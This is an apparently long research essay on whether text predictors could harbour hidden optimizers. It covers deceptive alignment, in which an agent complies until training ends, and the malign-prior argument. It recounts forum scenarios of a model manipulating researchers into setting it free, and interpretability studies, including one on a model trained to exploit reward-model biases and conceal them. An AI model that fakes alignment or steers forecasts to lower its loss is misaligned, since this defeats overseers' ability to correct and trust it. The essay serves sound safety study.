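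The training method may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model favoured "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure, because the model then has to continue from any poor word choice it makes. The rabbit couplet came from a finished commercial model, and Lindsey and colleagues' experiments cannot distinguish what it learned by predicting text from what it learned in later training.

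## How a predictor could contain an optimizer with its own goals

A network that prepares its rhyme at the line break is planning in order to predict. People who worried about GPT-3's successors were often concerned about a network that searches for outputs serving a different objective, and predicts text well only as long as doing so helps achieve that objective. Evan Hubinger wrote that language modelling met all the conditions for producing learned optimizers, presumably meaning the conditions in the 2019 paper. Text prediction meets some of these much better than others.

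### The 2019 conditions

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each halving of the options. Training can spend this effort in advance by tuning the network's habits, or it can build a network that does some of the searching itself whenever it runs. In their toy model, training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. A network that contributes x bits of search in every situation costs f(x) bits to build, so each situation receives

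(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a network that can narrow 1,024 options down to one (10 bits) uses 400 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone gives each kind 100 bits. The searching network gives each kind 70, of which 60 come from tuning with the remaining 600 bits and 10 come from search. With 100 kinds, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the searching network gives 6 + 10 = 16. In this example, the searching network does better than tuning alone when there are more than 40 kinds of situation.

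The toy model assumes that situations have nothing in common. Web pages share spelling, grammar and facts, so habits tuned on some pages help on others, even though nearly every page is new and N therefore seems very large for language modelling. Hubinger and colleagues call the toy model's assumptions questionable. They also think that when training a system takes vastly more computation than running it, training should generally do most of the optimizing and leave the network with finely tuned heuristics.

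Pressure to compress is another condition that could favour an optimizer. A program that can solve any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze, so a training method that favours short descriptions might produce the solver even if that maze is the only one in training. GPT-3 had fewer weights than training tokens and could not store all its training text. However, a general rule need not involve search. The ordinary method for adding numbers, for example, works on any sum without comparing candidate answers.

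Of these conditions, text best fits the one about human modelling. A system that can reason about people, who often act as optimizers, may be able to reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues add that modelling humans could help with any data that humans produced, which includes almost all of GPT-3's training text. The reuse is the weak point in this argument, because Hanna and Ameisen's finding that language models use separate circuits for planning articles and planning couplets suggests that machinery learned for one purpose does not automatically serve another.

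The remaining conditions concern the training method and the network. Gradient descent moves in small steps that lower the loss, so it may not produce a search algorithm if the algorithm is useless until most of it is in place. The regression experiments suggest this obstacle can be overcome, since one layer took a useful gradient step and a second layer improved on it. Limits on running time should make learned optimizers less likely, and GPT-3 has only 96 layers for each token. A memory would loosen this limit by letting a network build on intermediate results. GPT-3 can reuse internal values from earlier tokens, but each layer can read only what the layers below it computed, so a calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow has to pass through the text GPT-3 writes. "All of the boxes" is therefore too strong, and the conditions are also hypotheses. The paper expected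 learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

### How its objective could differ from prediction

Training scores a network's outputs, so two inner objectives that produce the same outputs get the same score. If a lamp always comes on ten seconds after someone presses a button, and never otherwise, an agent that maximizes button presses will behave exactly like one that maximizes light. A substitute goal can also be easier to pursue than the goal it stands in for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To avoid stubbing a toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. People don't need this reasoning because they evolved to dislike pain, and training might likewise give a network a goal that is easy to pursue and usually leads to a good score.

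A network can also score well because of a false belief. In another of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot's goal is to minimize the amount of stuff that exists, and it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

Log loss limits which substitute goals can survive training, because it depends on the probability the predictor gives to every token. If a predictor gave extra probability to text that praises machines, its loss would be slightly higher on every bad review of a printer, and training would remove the preference. An optimizer with its own goal is more likely to survive if that goal gives it a reason to predict accurately during training.

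The 2019 paper calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with an agent on a small grid. The developers want the agent to reach corner A, but its inner objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and training can change it after each of the first two runs but not after the others. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows this will go to A until training ends.

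Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for such behaviour, and language modelling meets them unevenly:

- The objective must extend beyond the next change to the weights. They think this is most plausible when a task has lasting consequences or requires planning from one training episode to the next. Next-token training on fixed text has neither feature.
- The optimizer must know that something is selecting it for a particular result. They imagine a stock forecaster that learns about its own situation from data on AI technology. A predictor trained on web text can read about language models, log loss and the companies that train them.
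- It must expect the threat of modification to end. Training does end for a base model, and public descriptions of language models explain this. To act on that knowledge, the model would also need to recognize that people were now using it, perhaps from a date later than anything in its training text.

The case for a deceptive predictor is therefore weakest in explaining how a lasting goal would arise. If one did arise, ordinary training might not remove it. Once an optimizer cooperates fully with training, its objective hardly affects its outputs, so training does little to change the objective.

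### What people feared from GPT-N

In July 2020, a LessWrong poster asked what could go wrong if people prompted GPT-N to produce alignment research. GPT-N was an imagined successor to GPT-3 that writes blog posts as well as a team of experts. One commenter mainly feared that GPT-N might be running a superintelligent optimizer that understood its situation. Because readers would find many different arguments plausible, the optimizer could argue compellingly for or against a claim, whichever suited its goals. In time, it might convince people that it was safe to take some step that would set it free. The commenter thought this unlikely for the next few models, and perhaps for all of them, because of how they were trained.

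The poster asked what objective the optimizer might plausibly have, given the incentives in training. One commenter proposed no objective and said it mattered more whether the network was doing something like search. The commenter argued that language is so hard that a fairly weak learning method could master it only by finding something agent-like, but was unsure how much weight this argument deserved. As stated, the argument applies to any hard task, and it doesn't justify the step from writing good text to containing an agent. Task recognition and induction heads explain part of what GPT-3 did without assuming an agent.

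In a second scenario, the model had an objective close to its training loss, so it would not have to hide an unrelated goal. It would seek resources, such as more computers, to make its predictions more accurate. To do so, it would need a goal that covered predictions it had not yet made. Training rewards the model for assigning a higher probability to the next token of an existing text, and getting more computers has never reduced its loss on that task.

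In the third scenario, GPT-N learns a distribution that matches human writing except on prompts that appear to come from people trying to automate AI safety. On those prompts, a fraction of its continuations manipulate researchers into building an AI with some particular goal. If 1 percent of the continuations were manipulative, the model would still give any real text at least 99 percent of its proper probability, so the log loss for an entire document would rise by at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Training would therefore do little to correct the flaw, even if the training text included such prompts.

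For this scenario to work, something must make training favor the altered distribution over the normal one. The commenter who proposed the scenario suggested that the network might have learned to model agents who deliberately produce such text to take over careless civilizations. The commenter compared this to a known problem with idealized prediction.

### Hypotheses that contain agents

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had described that problem in 2016. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction based on all possible computer programs. In a simple version, each program that could have produced the data so far gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prediction is the weighted average of what these programs output next.

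Suppose two hypotheses, M and H, give the same probabilities for the first billion tokens, and M is 10 bits shorter. M starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as H. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that M and H gave to each new token. This ratio is 1 each time, so after a billion tokens M is still 1,024 times as likely. If these are the only two hypotheses, M has 99.9 percent of the weight, so the combined prediction will follow M almost completely if M then departs from H.

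When the true text is available, a departure soon eliminates M's lead. If H gives the true next token a probability of 0.5 and M gives it 0.001, M's advantage falls from 1,024 to about 2. After a second such token, H is over 200 times as likely as M. But when people use a predictor to write, there is no true next token. The software draws a token to which M gives a high probability and adds it to the text, so the text provides no evidence against M.

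*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a 2020 restatement of Christiano's argument, argues that M could be shorter than H and still turn harmful. One program might predict what a person will type by simulating the person's surroundings, another by simulating our whole universe, and a third by simulating a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Because running time does not count, the third could be the shortest if the other universe has very simple laws. The example given is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. The author guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading the output might take only 16 bytes.

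The inhabitants of such a universe might realize that their actions influence predictions elsewhere. They would then have a reason to predict accurately for a long time and alter the prediction when someone relies on it for an important decision. They could also ignore universes they have no hope of influencing. If they care about only one universe in a million, they can devote a million times as much predictive effort to each universe they care about, which is worth about 20 bits. This advantage is one way M could gain its lead over H.

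*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that a program can predict well and then turn harmful without containing an instruction for when to turn. The program specifies only a simple universe, whose inhabitants work out the strategy for themselves. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that only predicts well, because it also has to specify when to turn.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that such programs would not dominate. In its model, the inhabitants live on the part of a machine that does the calculating, and the output is recorded on a separate tape that has no effect on them, so they can never observe which of their actions change the output. For example, a machine might have 80 output instructions, each of which writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing. There are then 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible combinations, and intelligence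 does not help the inhabitants guess the right one.

Christiano replied in the comments that the honest hypothesis has a similar problem, because hardly any simple output rules would happen to read the data from one particular camera on Earth. A civilization could try many channels at once by building enormous structures or running unusually energetic physics experiments. Even if it chose at random and had only a 1 percent chance of making the attempt, its hypothesis would incur a penalty of about 7 bits.

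The critic had another objection that is harder to answer. A program could include the 20-bit advantage directly, by favouring data on which people base important decisions. It would then predict as well as the inhabitants without containing anyone who might turn against its users. Christiano thought this would need additional code, but the critic thought the version with inhabitants would need just as much. Nobody can measure the lengths of these programs, so the dispute rests on intuition.

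### From ideal predictors to neural networks

No real predictor can run Solomonoff induction, because no computer can calculate its prior weights. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) describes this well-known problem and a second one, that a program's length depends on the machine chosen to run it. Predictions based on different machines converge as data accumulate, but long-run convergence would not ensure that any single important prediction is correct.

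The speed prior also changes the odds, by adding a penalty equal to the logarithm of a program's running time. If M is 10 bits shorter than H but runs a million times as long, it gains 10 bits and loses about 20, so H becomes roughly 1,000 times as likely. Simulating a universe until its inhabitants understand physics would take far longer than that. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a discussion from 2024, raises a more general doubt. The argument requires that understanding a prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. One participant replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

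Christiano nevertheless applied roughly the same argument to the implicit preferences of neural networks. A later review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how the argument might apply to them. A powerful AI might reason about which civilizations are likely to run simulations, conclude that it is inside one, and act as the simulators would wish, without having to simulate another universe itself. A commenter found it hard to imagine believing any such argument with more than 95 percent confidence.

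GPT-3 could not simulate a civilization in 96 layers, and there is no evidence that it reasoned about simulators. The calculation about odds applies better to networks like GPT-3 than the story about other universes does. If two networks predict the training text equally well, they have the same loss, so other features of training determine which one developers get. Whether those features make an optimizer more likely depends on how gradient descent works.

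### Whether gradient descent favours search

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from August 2022, argues that training usually doesn't favor networks that search internally. Human programmers like short programs, and search is often the shortest way to solve a problem. The post's extreme example is bogosort, a tiny program that wastes enormous amounts of time by shuffling a list until it happens to be in order. Gradient descent, by contrast, has a huge number of weights to adjust but only a fixed amount of computation to work with, so a network that uses its layers to compare candidates has fewer left for a better set of heuristics.

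The post allows that search may still work better in tasks with few patterns to exploit, such as randomized mazes. The argument also does not rule out what Demski called control, in which a network steers towards a result without comparing alternatives.

The disagreement in the comments was partly about what "search" means. The post's author measures search by how many candidates a process evaluates, so a person who solves a problem by analogy is hardly searching. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses the word for any general method that takes an objective and returns something that scores well on it. He argued that such methods become efficient by using heuristics that work on many problems, and that this is the kind of search that matters for learned optimizers. It could still occur even if brute-force search requires a lot of computation.

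Another commenter argued that gradient descent is more likely to find simple behaviours because more settings of the weights produce them. The author replied that training favours functions with a small norm (a measure of size), and that such functions need not have a short description. The later chess results count against the strongest version of the post's claim, because a network trained by gradient descent did learn to look ahead along several lines of play. But they fit the claim's exceptions well, because calculation helps far more in chess than in predicting most text.

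### Demski's wider definitions

In 2021, Abram Demski argued that the usual definitions of inner optimizers and deception might be stricter than necessary, because a network that steers effectively towards the wrong result could be dangerous whether or not it searches. He acknowledged the main argument for worrying less about networks that don't search, which is that nothing obvious would lead a network to memorize good strategies for a goal it was never trained on. When a commenter objected that his definition seemed to cover any capable system, he suggested restricting it to competent systems that are not myopic, meaning that their goals extend beyond the current answer.

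Demski also considered whether deception might be present before training begins. According to some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network with random weights already contains smaller networks that can do the task, and training mainly selects among them. Demski imagined a training process that produces good behaviour on the normal data and harmful behaviour on certain other inputs. If the network this process would produce was there from the start, ordinary training would not select against it, because it scores just as well on the normal data.

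One reply was that harmless candidates might greatly outnumber the harmful one. Another was that the special training might create the harmful behaviour instead of finding it, much as brainwashing could turn someone into a killer who had not been one before. A third commenter thought deception would improve a network's score only if it was fairly competent, since people who lie badly gain nothing by it. Demski had first thought of the argument as a reason to doubt that version of the hypothesis, and he still called it sloppy. The argument shows that harmful networks may exist among the possibilities, but gives little evidence about how often training finds them.

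### Testing a base model for hidden goals

Demski proposed an experiment that would train one model to predict which answers get upvotes on question-and-answer sites, then train GPT-3 further to write answers that the first model scores highly. If GPT-3's answers became better than those on the sites, he would take this as significant evidence of a kind of inner optimizer, because GPT-3 had probably been able to give the better answers all along. He already thought GPT-3 hid its abilities in small ways, such as by continuing a misspelled prompt with more misspellings.

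A commenter answered that these were correct predictions of how a poor speller would continue. Demski accepted that the training loss was the cause, since it rewards imitation over helpfulness. He also accepted that hidden information does not by itself imply an inner optimizer. An image classifier also contains more information about pictures than its labels reveal. His experiment would therefore measure how much information GPT-3 left unused, and a good result could not show that GPT-3 had withheld it for a purpose.

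Prompting a base model to act deceptively has a similar weakness. If the prompt describes an AI that has just learned that nobody is watching, a story in which it misbehaves may be the most likely continuation. To show that the model has a hidden goal, researchers would have to find it departing from its best prediction in a consistent direction across unrelated prompts and characters. Average loss is not sensitive enough to detect this, as the 1 percent example shows, so they would have to examine many generated continuations or the network's internal workings.

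Deception by a model trained with reinforcement learning does not by itself show that next-token prediction produces hidden goals. Reinforcement learning can reward outputs for their later effects, which can favor lasting objectives in a way that next-token prediction does not. To attribute a hidden goal to prediction, researchers would have to find it in the base model, before any further training.

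## What interpretability could show before 2023

Researchers have to look inside the network to find a hidden goal in a base model. By 2022, researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, could read some kinds of information from a network's internal values and change those values to see what happened. The best-known studies from that year give a good idea of what these methods could have found, although they were not designed to find optimizers.

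### What would count as evidence

To show that a predictor contains an optimizer in the 2019 sense, researchers would need evidence of:

- **An objective:** internal values that represent what the search is for.
- **A comparison:** several candidate outputs or plans, each with a score against the objective.
- **A causal effect:** a change to the objective or the scores alters the output in the way that a search would predict.

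For the predictor trained on records of maze walks, a researcher would have to find internal values that represent "ends at something red", several routes, and a score for each route. Raising one route's score should then make the network predict the first step of that route. None of these findings would be enough alone. A network might represent red things because the records often mention them, or two routes because both are common, and changing almost any internal value has some effect on the output.

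An optimizer is an agent only if its objective also concerns the effects of its outputs, not just the fit to the examples in a prompt.

### A board inside a network trained on moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT-style transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, each written as a square such as "E6", without the rules or any description of the board.

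The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization could not explain this, since the error rate was still only 0.02 percent after Li and colleagues took one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

They then used probes, small classifiers like the one Andreas used to detect an author's type, to look for the board inside the network. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Probes with one extra layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 percent on a network with random weights.

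A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal values until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors per position fell from 2.68 without the change to 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce.

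This is strong evidence of a causal effect, but the network was representing a board, not an objective. A search for good moves would need a representation of the board, but training on random games did not favor winning moves. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, whose players were trying to win. This second network's predictions depended on many squares that did not affect whether a move was legal, which is consistent with it having learned some strategy. But knowing which squares affect a prediction does not show whether the network compares possible moves.

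The finding about Othello boards has held up in larger models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that the models learned the board's layout (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*).

### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer predecessor of GPT-3, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The model assigns the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's in 99.3 percent of such sentences and, on average, makes it about 35 times as probable.

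To find the attention heads responsible, they developed a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they repeated the original run, but replaced one head's output with its output from the other sentence along a chosen connection, such as the direct path to the final prediction. If the preference for "Mary" fell, the head had been contributing through that connection. Working backwards from the output, they traced a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Together, the main groups carry out a simple procedure:

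1. Detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Reduce the attention that later heads give to "John".
3. Copy the remaining name to the output.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the difference between the model's log probabilities for the right name and the other name was still 87 percent of its original size.

This study bears most directly on comparison, since the network has two candidate names and suppresses one. But it suppresses the name that is repeated, without scoring either name against an objective. Wang and colleagues exploited this rule to mislead the model by adding a sentence that repeated the correct name. In one example, the text mentions that Mary had a good day before John hands over some milk. With these additions, the model preferred the wrong name ("John" in this example) in 23 percent of cases.

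The study also showed that researchers can easily miss part of a mechanism. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, the preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads took over. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected their circuit and the full model very differently. For some sets, the gap was almost as large as the model's original preference, so the circuit was incomplete. A researcher who disabled a suspected objective and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the network did not use it.

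### A direction for truth

A deceptive predictor might represent one answer as true and output another. Reading which answer it represents as true could help expose the deception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train a probe to do this without using any correct answers.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A linear probe turns the network's internal values for each version into a probability that the answer is true. Training adjusts the probe to reduce

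[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while an uninformative 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With one model excluded because it had already trained on most of the test tasks, the probe averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. For GPT-J, the only GPT-type model, the figures were 61.7 and 56.0 percent. A probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7 percent, so the method missed much of the available information.

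In the test closest to deception, a series of wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but did not lower the probe's. Burns and colleagues found that a series of correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may simply have confused the model, rather than led it to give answers that contradicted its internal information. They did not test the method on models that were actively lying.

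A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the training loss without tracking truth. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 when a question has an even number of words and 0 when it has an odd number, and gives "No" the opposite probability. Its loss is exactly 0, and the same is true of a probe based on any other yes-or-no property of the questions.

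Real probes picked up irrelevant properties. Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly distinguished "Banana" from "Shed". When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's.

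Alice's case matters most for the search for inner goals. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods of this kind to have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. A search for objectives would face the same problem, since an objective it found might belong only to a simulated character. Even a reliable truth probe would reveal only what a network represents as true, not whether it has an objective or compares plans.

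### Looking for search itself

In November 2022, NicholasKees and janus, two researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Searching for Search*, which they described as a loose collection of "thoughts and confusions". The post discusses how one might look for search inside a transformer, but reports no experiments and no discovery of search.

Search in a network may be hard to recognize because it may not look like a textbook algorithm. A person planning a long trip notices that any plan will probably involve a flight, then works on that part, instead of listing and scoring complete itineraries. If a network did the same, it might never represent a complete candidate, and researchers looking for scored candidates would miss the search. Transformers are also less likely to learn the more repetitive textbook algorithms, because each layer has its own weights. A transformer that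 needs to evaluate candidates five times in a row has to learn the evaluation step five times.

NicholasKees and janus suggested looking inside networks for a separate representation of a search's target. A general search method has to accept different targets, so a network that had learned such a method might represent the target separately from the search process. They also recommended training transformers on mazes or chess games, where search should help. Jenner and colleagues later found lookahead in a chess network.

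Other researchers doubted that an optimizer would form a distinct part of a network. They thought a transformer might instead combine many heuristics that each do a little of what a search would do, much as a grandmaster with one second to move relies on habits shaped by years of calculation. On this view, GPT-3 would use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and Go, although one search algorithm could play both.

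*searching for searching for search*, a post mostly written in 2022, concludes that looking for internal search may involve too many conceptual problems to be worth pursuing. According to the discussion of the post, the candidates in such a search might be whole probability distributions instead of individual words. It is unclear what a researcher should look for in that case.

### Why finding nothing proved little

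How much a failed search should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose someone thought there was a 20 percent chance that GPT-3 contained an optimizer, and a 5 percent chance that the methods of 2022 would have found it. After a failed search, the probability would be

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.19

The numbers are only illustrative, but there were good reasons to think the chance of detection was low. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which they describe as orders of magnitude smaller than the best models of the time. To their knowledge, theirs was the largest attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output, but it covered only one kind of sentence, generated from 15 templates. They also left the layers between the attention layers mostly unexplained, although the model could not do the task without them.

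NicholasKees and janus pointed out that a negative result also applies only to the form of representation that a method can detect. In an example that soon followed, Li and colleagues inferred from linear probes that the Othello network had no simple linear representation of the board. Less than a year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported linear representations in the same network.

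### Evidence from much larger models

GPT-2 small is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task with two names partly because researchers can compare its findings with the known circuit. But they can now run similar experiments on commercial models, as the work on rhyme planning in Claude showed.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied several Claude models using a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the internal values affects the model's chance of producing each possible token, now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. For a new prompt, the lens ranks the words that the model's current state makes it more likely to produce at some point, even if it never does.

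When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements produced the expected answer in 70 percent of 50 such prompts.

Another experiment came closer to showing a model comparing plans. The prompt gave a history of choices between A and B, stated that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Although the prompt mentioned both strategies, only the appropriate one was prominent in the lens. Swapping the representations of "repeat" and "switch" reversed the model's choice. This is good evidence that an internal representation of the chosen strategy controlled the output,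 but it doesn't show how the model compared the two strategies. The prompt also supplied the criterion for choosing.

The lens can also detect signs of an objective. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even at the start of the model's answer to "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared when the lens was applied to a comparison model without this training. But the researchers knew which words to check because they already knew the objective. They would have had no such list for an unknown objective produced by next-token prediction.

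The lens can also miss information that a model uses. When Claude continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked Claude how long a line was. Gurnee and colleagues call the method imperfect and note that it covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. The lens could therefore miss an objective that has no single-token name.

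They also compared a chat model with its base model, which helps separate the effects of prediction from those of later training. In one prompt, a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and said the pain was gone. While the chat model was still processing the user's message, the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". For the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels", as it did when the dose was safe. In similar tests, the base model gave much the same answers as the chat model, but representations of the assistant's reaction tended to appear only once it reached the assistant's part of the text. This suggests that later training, rather than next-token prediction, made the assistant's point of view influence how the model processes other people's words.

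## The reply that a predictor has no goals of its own

Nobody in 2022 could read a network's goals from its internal values, so people who thought a text predictor had none argued from how developers train it or from what words like "agent" mean. Forum discussions often mixed three versions of this reply:

- **Fixed text.** The training text already exists when the model predicts it. The model's outputs cannot change it, so training never rewards influence on the world.
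- **Separate scores.** The loss compares each prediction with a single token, so nothing rewards a worse prediction now for the sake of better ones later.
- **Characters.** Any goals in the text belong to its authors and characters. To call the predictor itself an agent is a category mistake, which means applying a word to the wrong kind of thing.

### What fixed text rules out

An example from Evan R. Murphy and Megan Kinniment's *Steering Behaviour* (2022) illustrates how fixed text discourages steering. Suppose the word "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text, followed 9,999 times by an ordinary English sentence and once by "~!@" and a long run of the letter "a". The run is very easy to predict, so a model that steered its text towards low loss would write "~!@" far more often than once in 10,000 times.

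If the model gave "~!@" a probability of one half, its loss would fall by about 12 bits on the one odd text and rise by one bit on each of the other 9,999. Its average loss at this position would rise by almost one bit. The easy run would not make up for this, because it appears in the training text only once, whatever the model predicts. Training would therefore push the probability back towards 1 in 10,000.

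This is a good argument about what training rewards, but training may also produce properties it does not reward. A system that reports the most accurate probabilities and a system that does whatever will lower its loss, including changing the world, give the same outputs on fixed text. They behave differently only when their outputs affect the world, which happens after training is over.

Two LessWrong users disagreed about how seriously to take this possibility. One thought the best predictor in a very hard domain would probably be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their consequences, because such systems are so general. This user argued that a capable consequentialist could work out how to influence its data without having practised. The other replied that countless systems would do equally well in training and then do something else, such as crash or display a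 picture of a paperclip, so doing well in training was no reason to expect a consequentialist in particular.

The critic also argued that gradient descent would have to build such a system gradually. A partly formed consequentialist would sometimes misjudge whether it was in training and try to influence something. This would make its predictions worse, so training would weaken whatever had caused the attempt. That makes the dangerous outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a system might acquire the goal only after it could reliably recognize training. The fixed-text argument removes one reason to expect a predictor to seek influence, but a hidden optimizer could still arise in some other way.

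### Forecasts that make themselves true

Once people use a predictor, its outputs affect the world. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because someone makes it. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (October 2019) explores this problem through an imaginary general-purpose prediction machine.

Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of a run on a bank, in which savers rush to withdraw their money. Savers read the forecast and react to it. If it is 0.5, a run follows half the time, and if it is 0.95, a run follows 95 percent of the time. Either forecast would be accurate. When a forecast p comes true in this sense, its expected loss in bits is

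−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected loss is 1 bit if the announced probability is 0.5 and 0.29 bits if it is 0.95. An agent that chose its announcements to minimize expected loss would announce 0.95 and make a bank run much more likely, even if it had no interest in banks.

Suppose developers train a predictor on old records from banks whose customers never saw a forecast, and half of these banks had a run. Predicting a run with probability 0.5 gives an average loss of 1 bit. Predicting 0.95 gives a loss of 0.07 bits when there was a run and 4.32 bits when there was not, or 2.2 bits on average, so training settles on 0.5. A prediction of 0.95 would average only 0.29 bits if it made a run 95% likely, but this can't happen in training because no prediction can change the records.

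The developers might later publish the forecasts and retrain the predictor on what happened. Its outputs would then affect its training data, but retraining would still not favour 0.95. Forecasts of 0.5 lead to runs half the time, so 0.5 would be accurate on the new data. The critic of the consequentialist predictor argued more generally that if a model makes the data easier to predict, every other model trained on those data benefits too, so training does not favour the model responsible.

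Companies could still create the preference in another way. If a company ran two forecasters in different cities, one announcing 0.5 and the other 0.95, and kept the one with the better record, it would be selecting for influence. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that judging oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) by their accuracy gives them an incentive to make events more predictable. This warning applies to this kind of selection, but not to next-token training on old text.

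An agent that minimizes its loss may even prefer a false forecast. Suppose that announcing a probability p of a run makes the actual probability 0.05 + 0.9p, so that 0.5 is the only accurate forecast. Announcing 0.95 leads to a run 90.5 percent of the time, so that forecast is slightly wrong, but its expected loss is 0.48 bits, compared with 1 bit for the accurate one. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that honesty gives the best expected score when forecasts don't affect events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that, for every such rule, there are situations where the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate even though exactly one accurate forecast exists.

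Repeated retraining instead moves the forecast towards 0.5. If a predictor starts at 0.95, runs happen 90.5 percent of the time, so retraining moves its forecast to 0.905, and the next round moves it to about 0.86. The same paper shows that repeated retraining and repeated gradient descent end at or near forecasts that come true. In this example, a predictor retrained on its own effects would stop exaggerating, while an agent would continue to exaggerate.

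### Harm without steering

A predictor's forecasts can do damage even if it has no goals. Stuart Armstrong's post *Predicting perverse donors* describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks the recipient to predict the amount, then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor gives £1 more than the prediction, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The result depends only on how the donor reacts to predictions, not on the original cheque.

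Armstrong thought real donors were rarely so sensitive. He worried more about forecasts that give people new ideas. A business owner who hears that next year's profit will be zero may close the company, which makes the forecast true. He doubted a simple sequence predictor would suddenly produce a highly manipulative forecast, but feared that an AI could gradually learn manipulation by learning which ordinary forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling. That would require feedback from its own forecasts, which training on fixed text does not provide.

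In a simulation, Armstrong compared predictors that treated their own influence differently. Each announced a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depended partly on the announcement. One predictor did not account for this influence and always announced the average of past outcomes. In 69.3 percent of 1,000 runs, it settled on a self-confirming value with an expected squared error of 16, although another self-confirming value had an error of 1. In the remaining runs, it got stuck at −5, with an error of 9. In both cases, it did worse than near the start.

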